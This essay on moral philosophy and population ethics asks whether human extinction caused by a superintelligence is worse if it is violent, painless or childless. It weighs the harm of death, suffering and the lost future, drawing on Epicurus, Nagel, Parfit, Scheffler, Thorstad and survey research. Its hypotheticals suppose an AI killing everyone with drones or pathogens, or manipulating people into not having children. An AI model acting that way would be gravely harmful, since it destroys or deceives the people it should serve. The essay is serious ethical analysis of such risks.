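# Does it matter morally how a superintelligence would cause human extinction?

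## How much of the badness lies in the deaths, and how much in the suffering?

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every kind of thinking. If one killed everyone, it would be terrible on almost all ethical views, but philosophers disagree about why. The reason could be the deaths, the suffering, the lost future, the wrong done by those responsible, or the loss of humanity itself. Whether a peaceful extinction would be less bad than a violent one depends on the answer.

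Five imagined extinctions help to separate these reasons. In the sudden case, a superintelligence kills everyone at the same instant, without warning or pain. In the week-long case, everyone dies over seven days, in pain and fear, knowing that nobody will be left. In the asteroid case, humanity dies out from a natural cause. In the childless case, a superintelligence talks people out of having children, and the last of them die about 120 years later. In the successor case, everyone dies as suddenly as in the first, but AI systems continue a civilisation afterwards.

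The sudden and week-long cases involve the same number of deaths and leave the same empty world, so if the week-long case is worse for those who die in it, the suffering must be the reason. The suffering's share of the total badness depends on how bad the deaths themselves are.

Almost everyone grants that both count. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) calls it the "consensus view" that extinction would be bad at least insofar as it caused suffering or involuntary premature death, and says that it is accepted even by most pro-extinctionists, who think a world without humans would be better than continued human existence. The agreement is narrower than it seems, because a sudden extinction would involve premature death but no suffering. Some philosophers hold the equivalence view, on which extinction is bad only as far as the process of dying out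 is bad. Torres points out that an equivalence theorist's verdict on the sudden case may depend on the old dispute about whether death harms the one who dies.

### Is a painless death a harm?

Philosophers call the claim that death can harm the person who dies the harm thesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, perhaps the most influential case against it is that of Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC. In his letter to Menoeceus he wrote that death is nothing to us, because while we exist death has not come, and once it has come we no longer exist. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

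1. Something is bad for a person only if it is bad for them at a time when they exist.
2. A dead person does not exist.
3. So being dead is not bad for the person who is dead.

Epicurus was a hedonist who based the first premise on the idea that all good and bad lie in sensation, but the argument does not require hedonism. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on death presents the difficulty as a puzzle about timing. If death harms someone, there must be a subject, a harm, and a time at which the subject incurs it. But the harm has not happened before death, and there is no subject afterwards. The Roman poet Lucretius, a follower of Epicurus, added an argument from symmetry, that the time after death mirrors the ages before our birth, which nobody regrets.

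None of this applies to the process of dying, which can hurt as much as any other experience, so an Epicurean can condemn the week-long case. The sudden case involves no pain or fear and leaves no survivors to be worse off, so an Epicurean who also holds the equivalence view has to conclude that it is not bad at all. More strangely, the same Epicurean would have to rank painlessly killing half of humanity as worse than painlessly killing everyone, because some four billion survivors would grieve and many would go hungry as economies failed. Few people will accept that conclusion, and most critics reject the argument's first premise.

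Thomas Nagel gave the best-known modern reply in his essay "Death" (1970). He described an intelligent adult whom a brain injury reduces to the mental condition of a contented infant. The man does not mind his condition and wants for nothing, yet something terrible has happened to him, because of the life that he would otherwise be leading. Nagel took death to be a misfortune of the same sort. On the deprivation account, which later writers developed from his essay, the harm of a death is a difference between two lives:

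harm of the death = (welfare in the person's whole life, had they not died then) − (welfare in their life as it was)

On this account, dying sometimes prevents us from being the subjects of wellbeing that we would otherwise have been. This isn't always so, because a death that cuts off only misery takes away no good and may even be a benefit.

Defenders of the deprivation account disagree about when death is bad for the person who dies. Fred Feldman held that it is bad timelessly, in the way that one life is better than another. Ben Bradley locates the harm after death, during the period when the person would have been living well, and others locate it before death, in the living person whose hopes the coming death will defeat. Against Lucretius, Nagel argued that the same person could have died later but could not have been born much earlier, so only the time after death takes something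 away. *Death's Distinctive Harm* reports that philosophers who accept the harm thesis still disagree about the subject and time of the harm but largely agree that its nature is deprivation. Rubio (2021), however, argues that deprivationism is flawed because it makes the harm of death extrinsic and merely instrumental, and he also finds the alternatives he considers inadequate.

On the deprivation account, painlessness makes the sudden extinction only slightly less bad, because each person still loses all the good years they would have had, as in the week-long case.

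The account compares a death with what would have happened otherwise. For extinction, the sensible comparison is between the whole event and its absence, which means asking what all these people would have had if the superintelligence had killed none of them. Taking the deaths one at a time, as we can with ordinary deaths, can give the wrong answer. The nearest alternative for a single victim may be a world in which she lives and everyone else still dies. Her life there would be short, frightened and solitary, so she would lose little by dying, or even gain. The same holds for every other victim, so the 8.3 billion deaths would add up to hardly any harm. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit similarly considered the combined effect when several agents together cause a harm that no single one of them could have prevented.

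Jeff McMahan, in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), accepted that death harms by taking away future goods but denied that every lost year counts in full. If it did, the worst time to die would be at the start of life, yet many people think death is less bad for a newborn than for a twenty-year-old student. McMahan explained this judgement by what he called time-relative interests. A person's present interest in a future good depends on how good it would be and how strongly the person is now connected, through memory, lasting character and plans for the future, with the person who would enjoy it. A newborn has almost no such connections with the adult it would become. The harm of a death is then the sum of the lost goods, each discounted for weak connection.

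His case of the Cure, which Timmerman quotes at length in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, illustrates the idea. You are twenty and have a disease that will kill you within five years. A treatment would give you about sixty more happy years, but it would erase your memory and replace your character and values. On the plain deprivation account, taking the treatment is much better for you. Those who hesitate seem to care about more than the number of good years ahead. Bradley replied that the treatment is still in your interest. Timmerman suggests a way to accept both the hesitation and Bradley's reply, which is that it may be right to take the cure and also right to lament it.

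If extinction is sudden and painless, McMahan's discount reduces the total harm and changes who is harmed most. Babies and small children lose the most years, but the largest individual losses now fall on older children and young adults. The total remains enormous because most adults have strong ties to the coming decades of their own lives, and only the Epicurean view reduces it to zero.

### Does it matter that everyone dies together?

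Mogensen (2023) observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that even if humanity survives, billions of people will die, many of them horribly and before their time. According to Mogensen, the key difference seems to be that others will survive them. This matters largely because of the people who would have come later, but it may also affect how bad death is for the person who dies.

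In *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) uses the title to mean the continuation of other people's lives after one's own death. He begins from the fact that few of us hope to outlive everyone we love. This is partly because we care about them and do not want them to die early. A less noble reason is that whoever dies first escapes the grief, and it is easier to lose everything at once than to lose one friend after another and then one's own life.

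A sudden, simultaneous extinction would be less bad in one way, because nobody would be left to mourn. This would avoid considerable grief. If, to use invented figures, each of 8.3 billion ordinary deaths left five people in serious grief for a year, the total would be more than 40 billion person-years of grief.

Scheffler also gives a reason on the other side. People whose friends and family will go on living can picture the future as a place where they are known and missed, which he compares to a party they had to leave early. Without survivors, they can't picture the future that way, or expect anyone to finish what they began. Cancer researchers, for example, work towards a cure they may never see, and parents spend decades raising children they expect to outlive them.

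On a hedonist theory of welfare, the fact that nobody survived cannot harm people who die without warning and never learn of it, because it makes no difference to how any moment feels. It can harm them on theories that count the fulfilment of a person's desires or the success of their projects. Scheffler remarks that hardly anyone would shrug off the news that the earth would be destroyed a month after their own death. This gives some support to the second kind of theory, because it shows that people care about things they will never experience.

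Timmerman holds that the loss is easy to overstate. He accepts that a project is more meaningful the more it benefits others, so the cancer researcher does lose something. But he argues that most people spend their lives on projects that are meant to benefit people who already exist, and that the absence of later generations leaves these projects largely intact. He imagines an artist, Alice, carving an ice sculpture for a single evening's exhibition. It will melt by dawn, and the guests will enjoy it just as much whether or not humanity has a future. This argument applies to extinction by infertility, because the living complete their lives, but not to sudden extinction, in which the doctor and the patients die at the same instant and the guests never reach the exhibition.

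If everyone dies together, therefore, no survivors are left to grieve, but nearly everything the victims were working for fails, which is a further harm to them if people can be harmed by failures they never feel. For most victims this further harm is probably small compared with losing forty years of life, though a parent whose deepest wish was for her children to live on might disagree.

### Pain, fear and the knowledge that nobody will follow

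In the week-long case people have time to notice, and what they go through depends on the means. Torres imagines a superintelligence that attacks with lethal drones or synthetic pathogens while it undermines finance, farming and government, which would mean wounds and disease for some people and thirst and hunger for others. People would also grieve, since parents would watch their children die, or leave them alone in the last days. Dread can begin before any physical pain. *Not All Extinctions Are Equal*, an essay comparing ways humanity might end, includes a scenario in which people know they can no longer deflect an asteroid and have to wait for it to hit.

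All of these harms also occur in disasters that most of humanity survives. Torres argues that extinction adds another, and calls this claim the "no-ordinary-catastrophe thesis". People in trouble console each other by saying that it is not the end of the world. If they knew that humanity was dying out, that consolation would be false, and they might feel a kind of hopelessness and panic that no smaller disaster produces. Mary Shelley wrote about this in *The Last Man* (1826), whose narrator outlives everyone else in a worldwide plague. The people who suffer in this way are alive at the time, so an equivalence theorist can count their suffering in full without valuing the existence of future generations.

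Most of the argument for this special distress comes from two of Scheffler's thought experiments. In the doomsday scenario, you will live out a normal life, but you know that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler predicts that you would feel profound dismay and that many of your activities would lose their point. Medical research and political reform would lose theirs first, because their benefits lie far off. Work that depends on a future audience or on a tradition that others will carry forward would follow, and so perhaps would the wish to have children.

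That scenario mixes two causes of distress, since the asteroid also kills everyone you love who is still alive. To separate them, Scheffler turns to the infertility scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992). No child has been born for more than twenty-five years, and humanity will end with the last person now living, but nobody dies early. James described a world sunk in apathy and depression, where even food, music and sex have lost much of their appeal, and Scheffler finds the core of this description plausible. His "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to engage in them, and become emotionally detached from them. Yet almost no one is troubled by the fact that everybody now alive will be dead fairly soon. Scheffler concludes that, in some respects, the existence of future strangers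 matters more to us than our own survival.

Scheffler's conjecture is a guess about how people would feel, as he readily admits, and a novel is no evidence for it. He addresses one rival explanation, that people in the infertile world would suffer only because they had grown up expecting humanity to continue. If so, people who had always known they were the last generation would be as calm about it as we are about our own deaths. Scheffler thinks it at least as likely that such people would never gain any confidence in the value of what they did.

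In a Boston Review review of Scheffler's book based on the lectures, Mark Johnston objects to the comparison between humanity's end and our own deaths. He argues that we love people as mortals, in a way that makes some room for their deaths. We have never thought of the species as having a natural span, so its imminent end shocks us more. That would explain the difference in our reactions even if future strangers mattered to us less than our friends do. Johnston also complains that Scheffler describes the end of humanity vividly but mentions the deaths of our loved ones only in passing. In his fairer test, everyone you care about is in a prison that a bomb will destroy within the hour. You can save them, but if you do, a doomsday device will wipe out humanity after they have all died naturally. He thinks this test still needs adjusting because future people so greatly outnumber one's friends,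 and he says he does not know how he would choose in the adjusted version.

Timmerman grants that people might react as Scheffler predicts but denies that they ought to. He imagines a family that studies art for years to prepare for a visit to the Louvre, which burns down the night before they can see it. They spend the holiday on bicycle tours and visits to palaces instead, and enjoy it more than they would have enjoyed the museum. They are right to be sorry about the Louvre, but the fire was, on balance, good for them. Similarly, a last generation might replace its lost projects with others of equal worth. Timmerman accepts that some losses would be serious. People who had built their lives around becoming parents would find their preparations wasted, and teachers and paediatricians would eventually have no children to teach or treat.

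Given these objections, the special distress remains possible, but its size is very uncertain. It would probably matter least in the week-long case. A woman trying to find water for her son on the fourth day is unlikely to think much about the end of posterity. Scheffler himself had to set aside the deaths of loved ones for part of his argument, because the horror of them hides the other reactions.

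Suffering could matter far more in the childless case, in which a superintelligence persuades people to stop having children and humanity fades out over about 120 years. If knowing they were the last lowered the welfare of everyone now alive by a tenth for the rest of their lives, the loss would equal about 33 billion years of good life, some 200 times the number of person-years in a week of agony for the whole world. A peaceful extinction could therefore still involve a lot of suffering. The philosopher David Benatar thinks that coming into existence is always a harm and that humanity should die out by having no children. Yet Torres reports that he allows that the final generation might be miserable enough to justify creating some new people, in a "phased extinction" that would leave fewer people alive at the very end. Still, people who had freely chosen to be the last might feel little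 of the despair in James's novel, whose characters had no choice.

### How heavily would suffering have to count?

Counting both in years lets us compare the deaths with the suffering. About 8.3 billion people are alive. If they have about 40 years left on average, a sudden extinction would take about 330 billion years of life from them, and more if AI would have extended their lives. A week of agony for all of them would come to 8.3 billion × 7/365, or about 160 million person-years, which is about 1/2,000 of the years lost. For the suffering to be as bad as the deaths, a year of agony would have to be about 2,000 times as bad as a year of ordinary good life is good.

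The size of the population doesn't affect this result, because it multiplies the lost years and the weeks of agony equally. The comparison is therefore between one person's forty lost years and one person's week of agony. The table lists some possible weights and the trade-off each implies within a single life.

| Badness of agony relative to the goodness of ordinary life | Good life worth giving up to avoid one day of agony | Share of the badness of the week-long case due to suffering |
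|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 day | 0.05% |
| 10 | 10 days | 0.5% |
| 100 | about 3 months | 5% |
| 2,000 | about 5½ years | 50% |
| 20,000 | about 55 years | 90% |

The figure of 2,000 is an average and depends on several assumptions. For a man of eighty-five with five years to live, the week of agony equals the loss of life at a weight of only 260. The required weight rises to 3,900 for a small child with seventy-five years ahead. If the deaths were spread evenly over the week, people would suffer for three and a half days on average and the required weight would double. A longer ordeal would lower it, to 40 for a full year of agony before death. McMahan's discount lowers it too. If, to take an arbitrary rate, a future good counted for two per cent less with each year of distance, forty years would count as about twenty-seven and a half, and the required weight would fall to roughly 1,400. For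 an Epicurean, the lost life is no harm, so suffering makes up the whole of the harm at any weight.

The philosopher C. I. Lewis proposed judging the value of an outcome by imagining going through all the experiences in it, and another philosopher, Roger Crisp, has applied this test to human extinction. We can use it to check whether 2,000 is too high. Suppose you could either die painlessly tonight or go through a week of agony, recover fully, and live forty good years. Anyone who would take the week gives agony a weight below 2,000. Many people surely would, since patients agree to gruelling treatment for far fewer years. Crisp cautions, though, that people who think about extinction are mostly not in great pain, so they attend to the good things they would miss. Someone on the third day of the week might beg to die instead. It is hard to see why the judgment of either someone comfortable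 or someone in agony should be decisive, and most people have never felt the worst agony and cannot easily imagine it.

A weight in the tens or low hundreds fits most of the choices people make about their own lives. With any such weight, the deaths account for more than nine-tenths of the badness of the week-long case, so the sudden case is nearly as bad. But some philosophers would set the weight above 2,000, and some reject the idea of a finite weight.

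The best-known way of doing so gives extreme suffering lexical priority, which means that no amount of happiness can outweigh it, whereas milder pains trade off against pleasures in the usual way. The most prominent version is lexical threshold negative utilitarianism, which is close to the views behind much of the concern about s-risks, the risks of outcomes with suffering on an astronomical scale. If the agony in the week-long case passes the threshold, it makes that case worse than the sudden one by more than the loss of any number of years could. The priority depends on the suffering's intensity, so a week of moderate fear and hunger would not trigger it, but a few hours of burning might.

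Its supporters can point out that people in the worst pain would agree to anything to make it stop, and that happiness elsewhere does nothing for the person in torment. But the view faces serious objections. If extreme agony always outweighs lost years, then adding one person's week of torture to the world is worse than painlessly killing 8.3 billion people. The view also requires a threshold at which pain becomes extreme. Two pains could fall on either side of it and be so similar that the sufferer can barely tell them apart, yet no amount of the milder pain, even a million years of it for everyone alive, could be as bad as a moment of the other. A defender may reply that the threshold is blurred, or that it marks a real change, such as the point at which the sufferer would give up everything else for relief, but a very large jump in value must still occur somewhere along a series of very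 small steps. The view also fits badly with ordinary risk-taking, since anyone who drives to a concert accepts a small chance of dying in agony for a modest pleasure.

The objection most relevant to extinction is that continued life also contains extreme suffering, all of which a sudden end would prevent, so the lexical view seems to recommend such an end. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on the Weight of Suffering* takes this to be Mogensen's main objection to the view and offers two answers. The first is that the principle is only a fragment of a theory of which populations are better than others, so one can combine it with further principles that imply a different verdict on extinction. The second is that the objection assumes extinction is bad, which one may reasonably doubt, especially if it came about because people chose not to have children. The first answer requires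 the additional principles to be strong enough to limit a consideration that was supposed to override everything else. The second doesn't help with sudden extinction, because nobody chooses anything in that case.

### Can intuitions about billions of deaths be trusted?

Anyone who compares the two cases by how they feel needs to account for how feelings respond to large numbers. The psychologist Paul Slovic uses the term "psychic numbing" to describe how sympathy weakens as the number of victims grows. Torres illustrates this by comparing a murder spree whose victims rise from three to four with a war whose dead rise from 1,984,723 to 1,984,724. Each increase is one more death, but only the first provokes any feeling.

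Experiments have found the effect at much smaller scales. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) gave people a chance to donate part of the five dollars they had just earned to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about a single girl, with her name and picture, gave on average about twice as much as those who read statistics about millions of people. When people saw both the girl and the statistics, donations fell most of the way back to the lower amount. David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997) asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a grant of ten million dollars. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were at risk, so people seemed to value each life less when more were at risk. Neither experiment involved anything close to billions of deaths, and donating a few dollars differs from judging how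 bad an event is, but nothing in the results suggests that sympathy recovers at higher numbers.

As a remedy for numbing, Torres proposes the "decomposition method": replace "a million deaths" with "100,000 deaths, plus 100,000 deaths", and so on up to the full million, so that the number feels worse. Written this way, 8.3 billion deaths would take 83,000 entries. The method depends on the badness of deaths increasing in proportion to their number. Most people accept this for small numbers, but some philosophers deny it even then. John Taurek, in "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), argued that no one suffers the sum of many people's losses. Numbing doesn't refute his view, but it does make our similar reactions to very different death tolls poor evidence for it, because we would react the same way if he were wrong.

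Numbing matters less than one might expect when we compare the sudden case with the week-long one. It dulls our response to billions of deaths and to billions of weeks of pain alike, and the number of people cancels out of the ratio, so we can ask the question about a single person, for whom we can still feel sympathy. But another distortion remains even then. A week of agony is easy to picture, while forty lost years are hard to picture because the breakfasts and friendships that would have filled them never happen. Someone who feels that the week-long case is many times worse than the sudden one may have a considered view about the weight of pain, or may have pictured the pain but not the lost years.

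## Is losing humanity's whole future worse than losing everyone alive?

The sudden and week-long cases leave the same empty world, so comparing them cannot show whether that emptiness is itself a loss. On a further-loss view, it is a loss, and some people who hold that view think it far outweighs the billions of deaths. Their best-known argument comes from the closing pages of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. Peace is the best outcome and extinction the worst. He then asked whether the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war is greater than the difference between that war and extinction.

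With today's population, a war that killed 99 per cent of people would kill about 8.2 billion, and extinction would add another 83 million deaths. If we count only the dead, the difference between peace and the war is therefore much greater than the difference between the war and extinction. Parfit expected most people to agree, but he believed that the second difference was very much greater. He pointed out that the earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, so the survivors of the war might have nearly all of human history ahead of them.

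Parfit thought that two groups could agree with him for different reasons. Utilitarians would regret the lost happiness, and others would regret the end of science, art and moral progress. Of these losses, only the lost happiness is well suited to numerical estimates.

### The total view and its rivals

On the total view, an outcome's value is the sum of the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. An extra good life therefore always improves the outcome and, as Mogensen notes, does so by the same amount however large the population already is. Person-affecting theorists deny that the extra life improves the outcome, because if it is never lived, nobody exists for whom its absence is a loss.

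Parfit's conclusion follows from the total view if the future is large enough. Suppose we measure welfare in years of good life, give people now alive forty more years on average, and let a future life last seventy. Let F be all the good years that future people would have after peace, and R the part of F that goes missing while the survivors of a 99 per cent war rebuild. In billions of years:

loss from peace to the 99 per cent war = 327 + R

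loss from the 99 per cent war to extinction = 3 + F − R

Extinction is the greater step whenever F is more than 324 + 2R. If rebuilding were quick, 4.6 billion future lives, about 36 years of births at the present rate, would be enough to meet this condition. The argument would still hold if humanity's future were far shorter than Parfit's billion years.

The average view ranks outcomes by average welfare per life. Suppose, with invented figures, that the roughly 120 billion people born so far have an average welfare of 30 points, and that future people would average 60. A future of 130 billion people would raise the overall average from 30 to about 46, and a future of 500 trillion would raise it to almost 60. The larger future contains nearly 4,000 times as many people, but losing it would be less than twice as bad. If future people also averaged 30 points, losing their lives would not matter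 at all on this view.

The average view has few defenders, mainly because it can favor creating miserable people. In a case of Parfit's that Mogensen retells, most people have lives much worse than nothing, and any children they had would suffer slightly less than they do. Having the children would raise the average, so according to the average view it would make things better. Mogensen reports that most population ethicists find this extremely implausible. But non-philosophers tended to approve of adding miserable people who raised the average when he and his colleagues showed them concrete examples of such populations.

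The average view also makes the value of human survival depend on creatures we can't affect. If animals count, and if their lives so far have been worse than nothing on average, as some writers suspect, then adding even slightly bad human lives could raise the average. Variable-value views behave like the total view when few individuals exist and like the average view when many do, so they have the same problem in a world where many individuals have already lived.

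Critical-level views also add up the value of lives, but first subtract a fixed amount, the critical level, from each one. If the critical level is 10 points, a life worth 60 adds 50, and Parfit's conclusion still holds, though the loss of the future is slightly smaller. If the level is 55, the same life adds only 5. A future of lives worth 50 points each would then be worse than extinction, and would be worse the longer it lasted.

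Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, objects that views with a positive critical level imply extinction is better than an endless series of generations whose lives are all barely worth living. He presumes that almost everyone would prefer the generations. These views also imply what philosophers call sadistic conclusions: adding a few tormented people is better than adding a great many people whose lives are good but fall below the critical level.

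### How many people would there be?

Writing about nuclear war in 1983, the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people were yet to come, or about 60,000 for each person now alive. He assumed a steady population, lives of about a hundred years, and another ten million years for humanity, which he took as typical for a successful species. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has given larger figures. If Earth held a billion people for a billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10¹⁶ lives, an estimate he called conservative. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he calculated that a civilisation could create at least 10⁵⁸ lives by using the energy of all the stars it could reach to run simulated human minds.

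These figures describe what could happen if things went well. A more cautious model starts from the chance that they won't. If humanity faces the same small risk of extinction every year, the expected time until it happens is one divided by that risk, and

expected future births = births per year ÷ annual risk of extinction

About 130 million children are born each year. If that rate holds and the annual risk of extinction is one in a thousand, the expected number of future births is 130 million ÷ 0.001, or 130 billion, about 16 for each person now alive. The table shows what the total view implies for the sudden case under each assumption, using the same forty and seventy years as before.

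| Assumed future | People yet to be born | For each person now alive | Share of the total loss due to the deaths of the living |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk of 1% a year | 13 billion | 1.6 | 27% |
| Constant risk of 0.1% a year | 130 billion | 16 | 3.5% |
| Sagan: ten million years | 500 trillion | 60,000 | 0.001% |
| Bostrom: a billion years on Earth | 10¹⁶ | 1.2 million | 0.00005% |
| Bostrom: simulated minds | 10⁵⁸ | 10⁴⁸ | practically none |

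In every row, the future loss is larger than the loss to the living, but that doesn't guarantee Parfit's conclusion that going from a 99 per cent war to extinction is a greater loss than going from peace to the war. If the survivors took a thousand years to grow back to today's numbers at a steady rate, with an annual extinction risk of one in a thousand throughout, about half of the expected future would be lost in the meantime. The war would then destroy about 5.2 trillion years of life, and extinction a further 4.3 trillion. On Sagan's estimate, a thousand-year delay hardly matters, and the further loss from extinction is thousands of times greater than the loss from the war.

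The figure of 10⁵⁸ also depends on simulated minds being conscious and having lives worth as much as human ones. Mogensen mentions the economist Robin Hanson's prediction that an economy of copied minds would rely heavily on copies that last only minutes or hours. On a critical-level view, each of these short lives would probably count as a loss.

### Why large numbers make the manner of extinction almost irrelevant

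On Sagan's estimate, the difference between a violent extinction and a peaceful one makes up about a hundred-thousandth of the total loss. Suppose someone could either ensure that an unavoidable extinction happens through childlessness rather than suddenly, so that 8.3 billion people live out their lives, or lower the chance of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point. On the total view, with 500 trillion people at stake, the two options are about equally good. On the cautious estimate of 130 billion, the second option would have to lower the risk by about 3.6 percentage points to match the first.

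Adding pain makes little difference to the comparison. If agony counts a hundred times as much as ordinary good life, a week of it for everyone is as bad as losing 16 billion years of good life. The cautious estimate of the lost future is about 9 trillion years. The week of agony rivals that loss only if extreme suffering counts tens of thousands of times as much as ordinary good life, or takes priority over all happiness.

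Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian who was among the first to state the total view clearly, considered a case in which humanity ends without anyone being killed. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he wrote that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" from a utilitarian point of view, given the common belief that human happiness is superior to that of other animals. He objected only to everyone refusing, and did not condemn individuals who stayed childless, since others were having more than enough children.

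Parfit cited Sidgwick in support of his claim about the destruction of mankind, a phrase that suggests bombs. But Sidgwick's example involves no violence, and people willingly choose not to have children. For a total utilitarian this difference matters little, because the same future is lost in the childless case as in the week-long one. Many people find it hard to believe that a generation which chose not to reproduce, and died in bed, would have done something nearly as bad as killing everyone. Someone who shares that reaction has to reject the total view, think the future much smaller than Sagan did, or hold that how wrong an act is can differ from how bad its result is.

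### Barely good lives and bad ones

The total view's most famous difficulty is what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. The view implies that for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit could not accept this, so he could not rest his case about extinction on the total view alone. He spent part of the same book looking for a theory that would avoid the conclusion, but did not find one.

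Mogensen shows how this difficulty could arise in the case of human extinction, through the effect on other species. Human activity has reduced the number of wild animals. By one estimate he cites, land vertebrate species declined by 28 per cent on average over forty years. If humanity vanished, a larger number of animals might live instead. If their lives were just worth living, then on the total view a world full of mice and sparrows could be better than a flourishing human civilisation, by the same arithmetic that leads to the repugnant conclusion. Mogensen stresses how uncertain this is, partly because only a technological species could protect life on Earth when the sun grows too bright in about a billion years.

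One response still adds up welfare across lives but measures it in two dimensions. Each life gets a pair of numbers, the first for higher goods such as autonomy and understanding and the second for simple pleasures. We total each number across lives and compare the second totals only when the first are equal. A population at (100, 0) is then better than any number of lives at (0, 1), which blocks the repugnant conclusion. The view still supports Parfit's verdict on extinction, because the lost future would contain a great deal of the higher goods. The drawback is that even a tiny amount of the higher goods outweighs any quantity of simple pleasure.

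A large future also makes extinction worse only if that future is good. Fanciullo compares extinction with an indefinite future in which everyone is miserable and nothing can improve, and he thinks extinction is clearly better. He then imagines a series of futures that starts with one where every life is barely bad. Each future after that replaces one barely bad life with a barely good one, until every life is barely good. If only welfare matters, survival becomes better than extinction once total welfare turns positive.

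How good our own future would be is a matter of judgement. In a large international survey that Mogensen cites, about 84 per cent of people called themselves very happy or quite happy, although critics think such reports are exaggerated. Counting animals makes the judgement harder, since the United States alone raised nearly nine billion chickens for meat in 2007, and their welfare is disputed. Parfit returned to the question in *On What Matters* (2011), where he wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good.

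Doubt about whether the future would be good or bad reduces the expected loss from extinction, but doesn't necessarily make it small. If a good future has a 60 per cent chance and an equally bad one 40 per cent, the expected value is a fifth of that of a certain good future. A fifth of Sagan's 60,000 future lives for each living person is still 12,000. But if the chances were reversed, the same arithmetic would make extinction enormously good. The larger the estimate of future lives, the more it matters if we are too optimistic or too pessimistic about the future's quality. Someone who put the chances at exactly 50 per cent would count only the harm to the living.

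### Thorstad's case against the large estimates

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in "Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk" (2023) that mistakes in calculations like Bostrom's inflate the value at stake, often by many orders of magnitude. The paper builds on an earlier one about how extinction risk might change over time.

His first complaint concerns how the calculations describe risk. Bostrom asks what a tiny reduction in the risk of losing humanity's whole future would be worth. But humanity could lose that future in any of millions of centuries, so even a tiny reduction in the overall risk requires nearly all of those centuries to be very safe. For humanity to have just one chance in a hundred million of lasting a billion years, the risk in a typical century would have to be below about two in a million. Anyone who thinks we face a risk of several per cent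 this century has to explain how the risk could fall that low and stay there.

The second mistake is to ignore the risks that remain after humanity survives the present danger. If the risk of extinction is r in every century, then humanity, if it survives this century, can expect to last another (1 − r)/r centuries. If r is one in five, that is four centuries, with about 52 billion births. In this model, removing all of this century's risk gains only as much value as one century contains, however high r is, because a higher r makes extinction this century more likely but also shortens the future that survival would secure.

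Mogensen raises a related puzzle about what we should compare extinction with. If humanity would otherwise die out slightly later from the same cause, extinction now takes away very little. For example, an attack by one superintelligence would destroy almost no future if another was certain to succeed the following year. The loss therefore depends on what else would have threatened humanity, though this doesn't show that extinction is harmless.

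Thorstad's third complaint is that large estimates of the future population depend on people filling whatever space is available. Birth rates have fallen below replacement in much of the world, and many demographers expect the population to peak this century. If each generation were a quarter smaller than the last, starting from today's births, then even without a catastrophe only about 15 billion more people would ever be born, which is fewer than two for each person now alive.

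Defenders of the large estimates usually answer that the present danger is temporary. Toby Ord, whom Mogensen quotes, calls today's risk unsustainable and argues that this period is unlikely to last more than a few centuries, because humanity will either destroy itself or learn to control its technologies, perhaps helped by settlements on other planets. Thorstad replies that the risk would have to fall soon and by a very large amount, and he finds the arguments for this weak.

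He may well be right about what is likely, but an expected value also includes unlikely outcomes. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the annual risk will soon fall to one in ten million, with births staying at 130 million a year. That chance alone adds 1.3 trillion expected births, ten times the cautious total. To lower the estimate, a critic has to argue that such safety is extremely unlikely, or that small chances of huge futures should count for less than their expected value. Even on Thorstad's more pessimistic assumptions, the people who would never be born usually outnumber those who would be killed several times over.

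### Do people agree with Parfit?

Parfit made a prediction about other people's judgements as well as a claim about value. Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested that prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), and Schubert (2018) described the project in a talk. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills 100 per cent. The researchers used 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible, and they dropped the reference to nuclear war. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying or the one between 80 and 100 per cent dying.

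Most people answered as Parfit had expected. Of the British participants who reached this question, 23 per cent thought the step from 80 to 100 per cent was greater. Other groups saw different versions of the question. One was about zebras instead of people. In another, 80 or 100 per cent of people were sterilised rather than killed. A third added a reminder to think about the long-term consequences, and a fourth described a very long future, free of war and sadness, if humanity survived. The table shows the percentage of each group who thought the step to extinction was greater.

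| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People working on or committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing, no prompt | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Very good future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

The samples contained 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States, 196 students and 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. Only people who gave the expected ranking were asked the second question, so the percentages exclude everyone else, including a third of the students in the unprompted group.

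The sterilisation version is the most relevant to the childless case. The rise from 23 to 47 per cent in Britain was very unlikely to be due to chance. In the United States, the rise from 19 to 29 per cent narrowly missed the usual threshold of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Across both countries, the figures were 39 per cent for sterilisation and 22 per cent for killing. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on immediate death and suffering, which are nearly as great when 80 per cent of people die as when everyone does, and that removing the deaths lets them notice the lost future.

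However, their participants never compared sterilisation with killing, so we can't tell from the result whether they thought a childless extinction would be less bad than a violent one. The result shows that the end of humanity made up a larger part of a smaller harm. A surprising number of people still thought the first step was greater when nobody died (53 per cent in Britain and 71 per cent in the United States). A focus on death cannot explain their answers. They may have been thinking of the 6.6 billion people who would lose the chance of a family against their will, or they may not care much whether later generations exist.

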